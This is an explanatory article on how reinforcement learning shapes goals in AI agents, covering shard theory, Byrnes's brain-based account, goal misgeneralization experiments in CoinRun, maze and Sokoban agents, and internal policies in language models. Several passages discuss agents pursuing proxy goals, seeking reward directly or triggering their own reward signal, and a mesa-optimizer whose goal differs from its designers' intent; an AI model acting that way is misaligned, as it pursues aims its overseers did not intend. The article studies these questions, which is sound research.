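The modular agents had several goals because engineers gave each learner its own reward. In most other agents, one reward signal trains one network, so it is less obvious that the agent would have several goals. Some researchers expect such training to produce an agent that seeks reward itself, or something very close to it. Others expect a collection of narrower goals, each active in the kinds of situations where pursuing it earned reward during training. A third view, based on the brain, is that an agent learns many desires but compares them all on one scale.

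### How reward could build several goals

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* to explain how people acquire values. They think it also applies to AI agents. A *shard* is a computation that steers behaviour in particular contexts because past reward strengthened it there. Their main example is a baby who learns to like juice.

The theory assumes that most of the baby's cortex starts out with random connections, and that genes supply only simple reward circuits and some reflexes. One reward circuit responds to sugar. Eventually the baby's flailing brings some juice to its mouth, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just before. The sugar circuit can't detect which of them helped. David Udell, in *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests that the brain may use a rule as crude as strengthening whatever was active in the last 30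 seconds but not before. Such a rule also strengthens random twitches, but few of them last because they don't reliably lead to sugar.

A simple version of a standard training method, called *policy gradient*, shows how a strengthened computation becomes tied to its context. Suppose a tiny network decides whether the baby reaches out. It has two inputs, one for "juice in view" and one for "adult in view", and each is 1 or 0. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and reaches with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Both weights start at 0, so the baby reaches half the time. After a reach, training changes each weight by

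learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*) × input.

If the learning rate and the reward are both 1, a successful reach for juice with no adult around raises the juice weight to 0.5. The adult weight stays at 0 because its input was 0. The baby now reaches 62% of the time when it sees juice and still 50% of the time when it doesn't.

If an adult had been holding the juice, both weights would have risen to 0.5. The baby would then reach for an adult with juice 73% of the time and for an adult with empty hands 62% of the time. Udell expects early training to give an agent many *proxy goals*, which match the intended goal in training but differ from it elsewhere.

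In this formula, the reward only sets the size of the change. It isn't an input to the network, so the agent can learn to get juice without representing reward or aiming for it. Turner argues on similar grounds that we shouldn't assume agents trained with reward will try to maximise it.

The baby also learns to predict its surroundings. Suppose it knows there is juice behind it and happens to turn around. Seeing the juice triggers the grab it has already learned, the baby gets sugar, and its brain also strengthens the tendency to turn around. After many such episodes, the juice shard is a chain of responses that depends on where the baby thinks the juice is, even when it can't see the juice.

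Other rewards build other shards, such as shards for playing with toys and being with adults. A baby that kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back would get neither, so training should favour a planner that settles on one course. Pope and Turner compare the shards' influence on this planner to bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes plans more likely if similar plans led to juice in the past. A shard can do this without any planning of its own, perhaps by bringing juice to mind in situations where thinking of juice used to lead to a drink.

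In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope said that a person's values influence both which plans come to mind and how the person ranks them. Someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out. If shards affect plans in both ways, an experimenter who studies only how an agent ranks its options will miss part of their effect.

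### Shards as loosely coupled circuits

In 2023 the researcher Beren Millidge translated shard theory into machine learning terms. On his reading, shards are loosely coupled circuits within one network, and each circuit produces a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A circuit becomes more active the more the present situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded. The circuits compete because the network turns their outputs into probabilities, which have to add up to 1.

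For example, suppose one circuit adds 2 to the score for "go to the juice" and another adds 1 to the score for "go to the adult". If the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to its score, the agent goes to the juice 73% of the time. If an experimenter switches off the juice circuit, the agent goes to the juice 27% of the time and to the adult the other 73%.

Suppose an agent's single goal were sugar, and it approached juice and adults only as ways to get it. Damage to the part that handles juice would make the agent worse at getting sugar, but it should still go to adults only when they could provide some. An agent with separate circuits for juice and adults might go to an adult even when the adult had nothing to offer.

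Millidge noted that networks don't have to work like this. A network could first work out which action the situation calls for and then compute only that action. It could also be one tightly connected circuit, in which every reward slightly changes all behaviour. The evidence at the time was mixed. In the image-recognition network Inception V1, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and all of them are closely intertwined. Researchers had found more self-contained circuits in language models. But hardly anyone had examined large networks trained with policy gradients, the kind shard theory is mainly about.

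Intertwined circuits wouldn't refute the theory either, because two shards could share all their neurons and still be separable, like the functions Saha and colleagues studied.

### Many desires and one valuation

Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain influenced shard theory, describes a clearer form of arbitration. *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learns everything from scratch. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which produce innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the social instincts. A goal like getting out of debt develops as the Learning Subsystem learns about the world under the influence of these drives.

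On Byrnes's account, a decision begins when the cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the café". Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors then estimate its consequences, such as eating something sweet or feeling embarrassed. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information from the body into one overall value. If the value is high, the thought persists and controls behaviour. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another. A person choosing between the café and the gym thinks of one and then the other, rather than comparing two complete plans at the same moment, because both thoughts use many of the same neurons.

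Suppose the predictors score the café at 0.8 for food and 0.1 for rest, and a nap at 0 for food and 0.9 for rest. In a hungry person, the Steering Subsystem might multiply food by 5 and rest by 3, which gives the café 4.3 and the nap 2.7. After a large meal, the learned predictions are the same, but the Steering Subsystem might multiply food by −1. That lowers the café to −0.5 and leaves the nap at 2.7, so the person lies down.

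In this picture, conflict means that some considerations raise the value of a thought while others lower it. A person on hunger strike, for example, wants to eat and also wants freedom. Byrnes thinks both desires ultimately come from innate drives, with social instincts such as pride behind the wish for freedom, and that both affect the same valuation. Many people would instead describe this as a struggle between a primitive urge and a rational self. He also doesn't think the two subsystems are rival agents, because the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world and the Learning Subsystem can't keep a thought going without the Steering Subsystem's approval.

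Even with one valuation, the desires may be inconsistent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, also by Byrnes, compares the learning process to a simple-minded demon that edits an agent's desires. If the agent values an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent is thinking about, whether or not that caused the bad result. After many such edits, the agent may value the same plan differently depending on how it thinks about it.

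In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people might, on reflection, accept only the planner's values as their own. The theory he discussed has three valuation systems: the planner, the stored-value system, and a *Pavlovian* system, which makes animals approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones. In one experiment, animals kept approaching food even though it moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. Muehlhauser also quoted a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, that love and friendship might turn out to be in the stored-value and Pavlovian systems.

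This theory doesn't show that people have several goals, because the three systems can conflict even if they share one utility function. Byrnes doubts the division itself, arguing in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that neuroscientists borrowed the distinction between model-based and model-free learning from AI whether or not it fits the brain.

### Would training favour reward itself?

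Lawrence Chan, who condensed shard theory into nine claims in 2022, accepts that agents don't always seek reward, but he expects advanced agents to come closer to doing so because training selects for whatever earns the most reward. If juice always comes in red cartons, an agent that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks juice. If training also includes blue cartons and red toys, the agent that seeks red things does worse. As the range of tasks grows, fewer proxies fit all of them, and an agent that aims directly at reward has an advantage.

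Byrnes's account of learning suggests why this might not happen. On his account, desires change only in response to reward prediction errors. Once a child has learned how rewarding sweets are, eating them produces no error. If the child later finds out that a certain brain signal predicts the same reward, there is no error to make that signal desirable. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*.

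Agents can also avoid experiences that would change their goals. Udell's example is heroin, which activates the brain's reward circuits very strongly. Most people never take it, partly because they foresee that addiction would damage everything else they care about.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of training. Blocking protects an old goal only while that goal predicts reward accurately, and training on a wide range of tasks would produce many cases where it doesn't. An agent that can avoid those cases, as an adult can avoid heroin, keeps its goals for longer. In most AI training, though, engineers choose the tasks, so the agent has less chance to avoid them than the adult has to avoid the drug.

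### Other objections to shard theory

Nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one. Chan wrote that he wouldn't know how to identify shards in a network, or even in himself. This is a serious problem, because Lee and colleagues proved that one can divide a broad class of agents into any number of subagents. Without a test for where one shard ends and another begins, one could attribute almost any behaviour to shards.

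Other critics say the theory only restates a common view of neural networks as bundles of rules of thumb. It starts with simple shards, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with shards that plan and negotiate, with little explanation of how the first kind turns into the second. Turner replied that the common view is of many shallow rules side by side, while shard theory is about how rules build on one another until the whole is intelligent. He conceded a substantial gap between the simple shards and the ones that plan and negotiate.

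Another objection is that values seem to be partly inherited. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in people's political values, and that growing up in the same family often accounts for less. Critics see this as evidence against the theory that values come from experience and a few crude rewards. Pope and Turner think genes can't directly specify something like a fear of death, because the concept of death forms at an unpredictable place in the cortex. But genes could influence values indirectly, through the reward circuits or the way the brain learns. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although genes probably don't encode any mathematics.

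This reply shows that heritable values are compatible with shard theory, but it doesn't show that simple rewards are enough. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares people with dogs, whose brains have most of the same parts. A dog with the same experiences as a person would probably still develop very different values. Byrnes's account explains this more easily, because it includes a large set of drives specific to each species.

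Designers choose an AI agent's rewards, so the dispute about genes matters for AI mainly because shard theorists rely heavily on evidence from people. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports Pope's tentative guess that human learning provides 60% of the evidence about how an agent's goals relate to its training objective, and predicts that theory and targeted machine learning experiments will become more important.

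*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* also criticises the theory for leaving out much of human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits *conditioning*, in which rewards gradually make an action or object attractive. But people also pick up long-term aims by imitating others or being told things, and they can deliberately direct their attention. Someone on a diet may reach for juice without thinking, then remember the diet and take water instead. Such conscious thought connects separate experiences and can make a person's choices more coherent.

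Critics also complain that the theory makes few clear predictions. It doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines the bids, and the method of combining them can determine whether an agent has a stable ranking. Defenders answer that the theory rules out shards for things the agent's network doesn't represent and shards that no past reward reinforced. These claims are hard to test on people, because nobody has a full record of the rewards a person has received, but engineers can keep such a record for an AI agent.

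### Would reflection merge the goals?

Even if training produces many shards, they might not stay separate. Udell expects shards to grow as an agent becomes more capable, until some of them can anticipate what the others will do. He gives the example of a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. Several of her values together lead her to avoid experiences that would strengthen one she dislikes. Udell argues that if the shards could negotiate perfectly, the agent would act roughly as if it were maximising one blended utility function.

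Shards that plan ahead may also crowd out those that don't. Suppose an agent has a health shard and a candy shard, both with a score of 0, and follows each with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The health shard leads the agent to avoid sweet shops, so the candy shard earns no further reward and its score stays at 0. If the health shard's score rises by 1 each month, the agent follows it 50% of the time at first, 73% after one month and 95% after three.

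Reflection could also work by generalising. A person who wants to avoid death, make their family happy and gather resources for their tribe might conclude that human prosperity is what matters. If they keep combining aims like this, they may end up with one overall goal.

But the agent in the candy example always avoids sweet shops, while people often fail to. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* points out that nobody would need to diet if a conscious plan to be healthy always won. Byrnes thinks desires may become more consistent over time, as people find ways to reduce inner conflict or as incompatible desires undermine each other, but he calls this "no sure thing".

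Udell's account also leaves open what the goals would merge into. He suggests that shards look for a common rule that satisfies each of them in the contexts where it is active. Suppose one shard is active only at home and another only at work. Many rules would satisfy both, and two of them could lead to opposite actions on holiday. An agent that adopted one of these rules would be coherent, but someone who had watched it only at home and at work couldn't predict what it would do on holiday.

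Reflection would not necessarily weigh each desire fairly, either. Byrnes argues that thinking about oneself tends to trigger thoughts about how one looks to others, which activate social instincts such as pride. This gives the hunger striker's wish for freedom an advantage over hunger whenever the striker plans how to behave. An agent that reflects may therefore give extra weight to whichever goals are active while it reflects.

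Chan's list of shard theory's claims includes the rise of the more goal-directed shards, so an agent whose goals had merged wouldn't refute the theory. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asks whether the theory then describes only an intermediate stage. The question matters for AI systems that write out their reasoning before they act, because they have more opportunity to notice and settle conflicts between their goals.

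### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts lead to different expectations about several experiments. In the table, the last column describes an agent whose only goal is reward.

| Experiment | Separate shards | Many desires, one valuation | Reward as the only goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate two outcomes that always came together in training | The choice varies with the cues present | The choice varies with the agent's current needs | The agent picks whichever outcome it expects to earn reward |
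| Suppress one circuit | One pursuit weakens and the others continue | Suppressing a predictor removes one consideration, while suppressing the valuation disrupts every choice | The agent gets worse at earning reward but still seeks it |
| Give the same training in a different order | The final goals differ | The desires may differ, because the first good predictor keeps the credit | Given enough varied training, the goal is the same |
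| Let the agent trigger its own reward signal | It does so only if this serves a goal it already has | It does so only if it has come to desire the signal | It does so whenever it can |

If an agent ignores a chance to trigger its own reward signal, that alone doesn't show that it has several goals, because an agent with a single proxy goal, such as seeking red things, might do the same. Stronger evidence would be an agent that sought one outcome in some contexts and a different one in others, even though it could reach both in each context. Experimenters have separated outcomes in this way in small agents that solve mazes or play a game called CoinRun.

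Shard theory is harder to distinguish from Byrnes's account by behaviour alone, because both allow an agent's choices to change with its circumstances. The clearest difference is inside the network. If the network has one shared valuation, damage to that valuation should affect choices about juice, toys and adults all at once. If it has only separate shards, damage to any single part should not affect all three kinds of choice, unless all behaviour needs that part, as it does the parts that control movement.

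## What has been found in small reinforcement learning agents?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple video games in which two outcomes always occurred together, and then separated the outcomes. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies has lost its skills, which is a different problem.

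### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

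In training, collecting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right had all led to the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever such goal is easiest, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes visible progress on it more often. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

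Other games gave similar results. In one, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so the agent could use every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

### One training run, two proxy goals

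The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic, so the researchers could check what each had learned. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them.

In the next test, the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

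In the corridor, an actor can end up with a different goal from the critic that trained it. Suppose the food is on square 0 and each training walk ends when the agent eats. Steps to the left work out better than steps to the right, so training makes the actor more likely to step left everywhere. If we then remove the food and extend the corridor beyond square 0, the critic may still give square 0 the highest value, but the actor keeps stepping left. Training never taught the actor to stop at square 0, because every walk ended there.

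The CoinRun actor and critic therefore learned different proxy goals from the same reward and experience. Exactly what those goals were is less certain. "Move right" and "reach the wall" are simple descriptions that fit the behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues accept that others might fit too. Whichever descriptions are right, the actor moved the agent away from the place to which the critic assigned the highest value.

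Only the actor chooses actions, so this isn't a case of two controllers competing. The mismatch would matter more in an agent that uses its value estimates while acting, such as one that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. In such an agent, the actor might propose walking on while the value estimates were higher for stopping.

The critic has more influence during training. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 games with the actor and critic in separate networks. The actor's network carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken than a single network that served both purposes. The critic's network carried 48% less information about the action than the single network, but 35% more about which training level the agent was in.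 Information about the level helps to predict reward in familiar levels but is of little use in new ones.

When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra learning task, the information in the actor's network often changed too, although the two networks shared no connections. This happened because the critic's estimates shifted the actor's behaviour, which changed the situations the agent visited. The actor did not extract a larger share of the available information about value. A critic with its own proxy goal could therefore affect what an actor learns to seek.

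### Cheese or the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another network trained by Langosco and colleagues, which controls a mouse searching a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and in testing it could be anywhere. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The *decision square* is where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the top-right corner.

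Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 test runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It often went towards the corner instead, and in some mazes it reached neither. The researchers then tried to predict from three distances whether it would reach the cheese:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
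| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Using all three distances eliminated more than a third of the prediction errors. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has "multiple, context-dependent goals" and that features of the maze, rather than chance, determine which goal it pursues.

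They also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, the researchers replaced their contents with those from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

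The second figure would be zero if the 11 channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they must carry other information too. The contrast was weaker on a broader measure, the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. This change was 1.26% when the researchers chose the other maze without regard to the position of the cheese and 0.88% when they matched the position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

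The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer. When they set a number in one cheese channel to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. This worked best for places near the route to the corner and failed for many others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other circuits that track cheese.

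### Two goals or one rule?

The mouse's choices could also come from a single rule that depends on distance. Suppose it values cheese at 1 and the corner at 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. If both are ten steps from the decision square, the cheese is worth 0.60 and the corner 0.30, so the mouse goes for the cheese. If the cheese is 30 steps away instead, it is worth 0.21, so the mouse goes to the corner. An observer could predict these choices from distances alone, yet the mouse is coherent because it always values cheese above the corner before discounting, like the corridor agent with a single reward for food and water.

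The data don't fit this rule very well. The rule depends on how far the mouse must walk to each target, but the most useful predictor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. The number of steps from the decision square to the corner alone predicted no better than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues also found that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, which it shouldn't under the rule. They took this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the cheese goal, but leaving out this distance lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When they fitted the same model to 13 networks trained with differently sized cheese regions, distance to the cheese had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

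The mouse may instead seek only cheese but detect it poorly in unfamiliar places, and then go to where cheese used to be. That would explain why the distance between the cheese and the corner matters so much. The editing experiments are evidence against a simple failure of detection. Writing a high number directly into a cheese channel bypasses the earlier layers that detect cheese, yet the mouse still ignored many distant targets. However, the later layers may also respond less to signals from those parts of the maze.

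Two tests would help separate these explanations. The first would be to compare pairs of mazes with the same number of steps from the decision square to each target but with the cheese in different parts of the maze. A mouse following the discounting rule would make the same choice in both, while a mouse whose goals depend on context might not. The second would be to watch for mice that turn back. Under the discounting rule, a mouse heading for the cheese never does this, because each step brings it closer to the cheese and further from the corner. Fixed values for cheese and corner couldn't explain a mouse that set off for the cheese, then turned round when the view changed and headed for the corner.

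Evidence from inside the network could also help, but so far it is mixed. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference calculated for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. The two changes also worked when applied together, as one might expect if the goals have separate circuits.

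But subtracting the corner signal did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, so the experiment provides only half of a double dissociation. Subtracting the cheese signal did weaken the pursuit of cheese, but it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a mouse with a single valuation would also go to the corner if it saw no cheese. A more informative experiment would find the place where the network compares the two targets, if it has one, and check whether damage there disrupts both pursuits.

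So far, the maze results show that two outcomes influence the network and that an experimenter can weaken the influence of one, but not that the network's ranking of those outcomes changes with context.

### One ranking for many objects

A mouse can't have cyclic preferences between only two targets. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes. They trained each of 108 agents to reach either one object, such as a red cross, or two objects in a set order. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

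Training never required these agents to choose between objects. Even so, a model that gave each object a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Brown and Young call the preferences approximately coherent.

This is good evidence that small agents don't choose erratically between unfamiliar objects, but weaker evidence that they have a single goal or a single controller. If one circuit responded to red and another to crosses, and the network added their outputs with any fixed weights, the totals would also form a consistent ranking. Brown and Young also averaged each choice over 100 random mazes, which hides any effect of distance or layout. Averaged this way, the cheese-seeking mouse would appear simply to prefer cheese to the corner. Fitting separate scores to mazes with near objects and mazes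 with distant ones would show whether the ranking changes.

The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If both objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less. To explain this, Brown and Young built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum to a fixed level.

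In a simplified version, suppose every feature starts at 0 and training raises an object's value, the sum of its features, to 2. Training on a red cross raises both "red" and "cross" to 1. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between its two features. "Red" ends at 1.5 and "ring" at 0.5. If the second object had been a black ring, "ring" would have reached 1. Training on the red ring first and the red cross second would leave "ring" at 1 and "cross" at 0.5, so the order of training determines which shape the agent prefers.

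This resembles the blocking that Byrnes expects to protect old goals, and it fits his account and shard theory better than the view that agents seek only reward. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order probably matters only a little overall. The agents' training was also very narrow, and even people who expect advanced agents to seek reward would expect such training to produce proxy goals.

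Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent and used only one type of network, which limits how far their findings about particular features apply. Their agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour.

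### When does training favour the proxy?

A proxy goal can survive training if pursuing it earns nearly the maximum reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum reward. If training stops once a policy is within 2% of the maximum, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this claim in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

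They also studied a training method designed to avoid the problem, in which a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the mazes where the agent's *regret* is highest. Regret in a maze is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary gives it more and more mazes with the cheese somewhere else, until the mouse loses a lot of reward by ignoring it. The researchers proved that if the agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen.

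Regret-based training helped, but it didn't always work. With ordinary training on mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents learned to go to the corner instead of seeking the cheese unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes did. The most advanced one succeeded even when one maze in 100,000 did, but it needed to know the best possible reward in every maze.

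An adversary that doesn't know the best possible reward has to estimate it from the best the agent has ever done. This failed in a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary seldom chose those levels. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. All these methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the goals differ.

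Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no single threshold for the share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training needed only 1% in a game where the cheese was usually near a dish rather than in a corner, and CoinRun had needed no more than 2%. The required share probably depends on how much easier the proxy is to learn, which is hard to know in advance.

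### Competing plans in a puzzle-solving network

The agents described so far show little evidence of arbitration, but researchers have found it in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by model-free methods, yet it solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

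Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model-free agent trained to push boxes onto targets plans. They trained *probes*, small models that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes from both ends and replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

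To check whether these plans guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short and a long route and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network chooses between plans. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high number on a square roughly means "from here, go in this direction". When the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network extends each route square by square. If a route meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along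 it and erase it.

If two routes would push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the network soon dropped one of them. After the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both plans stayed active. The same mechanism appeared in four other networks they trained separately.

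So a network can learn to arbitrate between plans without anyone designing an arbitrator. However, the same connections build both competing plans, and both end with a box on a target, so they are two ways of reaching one goal, not plans from separate controllers with different goals.

That goal still differs slightly from the one in training. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward for each step, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They think the critic does measure length, probably by counting the active squares. If so, the planner and the critic also rely on different quantities, although both were trained on the same reward.

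Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. This network's goal does differ, but harmlessly, because the agent still solves the puzzle and at worst takes a few extra steps.

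## Do large language models contain competing policies and value estimates?

In the Sokoban network, the stronger of two plans suppresses the other. Researchers have looked for similar competition in large language models, far bigger networks that learn to continue text. A language model's actions are *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability, and these probabilities are its policy. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two controllers inside the model would conflict if, after the same text, one favoured "left" as the next token and the other favoured "right".

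### A provisional policy at every layer

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on each token's list separately. Each module reads the list, computes another list of the same length and adds it to the first. The list after the last layer is therefore the starting list plus everything the modules added. A final step turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

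Because the list has the same length throughout, researchers can apply the final step early and see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the result an internal policy. They calculated one for each layer, using the running total at that point, and one for each module, using only what that module added.

Suppose a model is choosing between "left" and "right", and the running totals after one layer give them scores of 1 and 1.5. That layer's policy is to pick "left" 38% of the time. A module in the next layer then adds 2 to the score for "left" and nothing to "right". By itself, this addition would make "left" 88% likely. The new totals are 3 and 1.5, so the policy is now to pick "left" 82% of the time.

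Tan and colleagues measured each policy's uncertainty by its *entropy*, which is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it falls from 0.66 to 0.48. In all the models they studied, from the Qwen and Llama families, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero at the top. It stayed high until the last three layers in Llama models but fell gradually in Qwen models. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward modules raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, hardly changed it in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it after that.

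Tan and colleagues describe the early rise as exploration, but the model doesn't try anything out at layer 6. Entropy may be high there only because the list isn't yet in the form that the final step requires.

They also trained internal policies directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Tan and colleagues first applied this training to the policy at layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, and then switched to the policy of the whole model. The number of steps they spent on layer 6 made a large difference:

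| Training steps on layer 6 | Average score on four maths tests (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training only) | 55.1 |
| 30 | 58.5 |
| 50 | 42.1 |
| 70 | 9.9 |

In three other models, a short period of such training raised the average by 1.0 to 3.7 points over the same ordinary training. The choice of layer hardly mattered in Qwen3-4B. In the other three models, the alternative layers the researchers tried gave worse results than ordinary training.

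### Why successive layers are not rivals

The internal policies often differ, so they meet the first condition of the working test for separate controllers, but they don't meet the other two. The total at layer 20 includes the total at layer 6, and removing layer 6's contribution would also change layer 20, because all the modules in between take the list that layer 6 passed on as input. Nothing selects between the two policies either, since the model always uses the last one.

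The training results fit this picture. After the first phase, the list at layer 6 had become more like the lists near the top, which suggests that the early layers had taken over some of the later layers' work. With too much of this training, layer 6's policy drifted away from those of later layers and the whole model got worse at predicting text, as one would expect if the later layers depend on input in a familiar form.

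The leading answer in a language model sometimes changes from layer to layer. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. Someone trying to name the capital of Illinois, for example, may think of Chicago before Springfield. Models generally showed stronger signs of two-stage processing on the questions with a tempting wrong answer. In three example models, the correct answer led in every layer when there was no tempting wrong answer.

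If Springfield overtakes Chicago halfway through the layers, a later module must have added something that outweighed the earlier modules' additions. Any competition is therefore between additions, which can come from the same layer.

### Parallel pathways that favour different tokens

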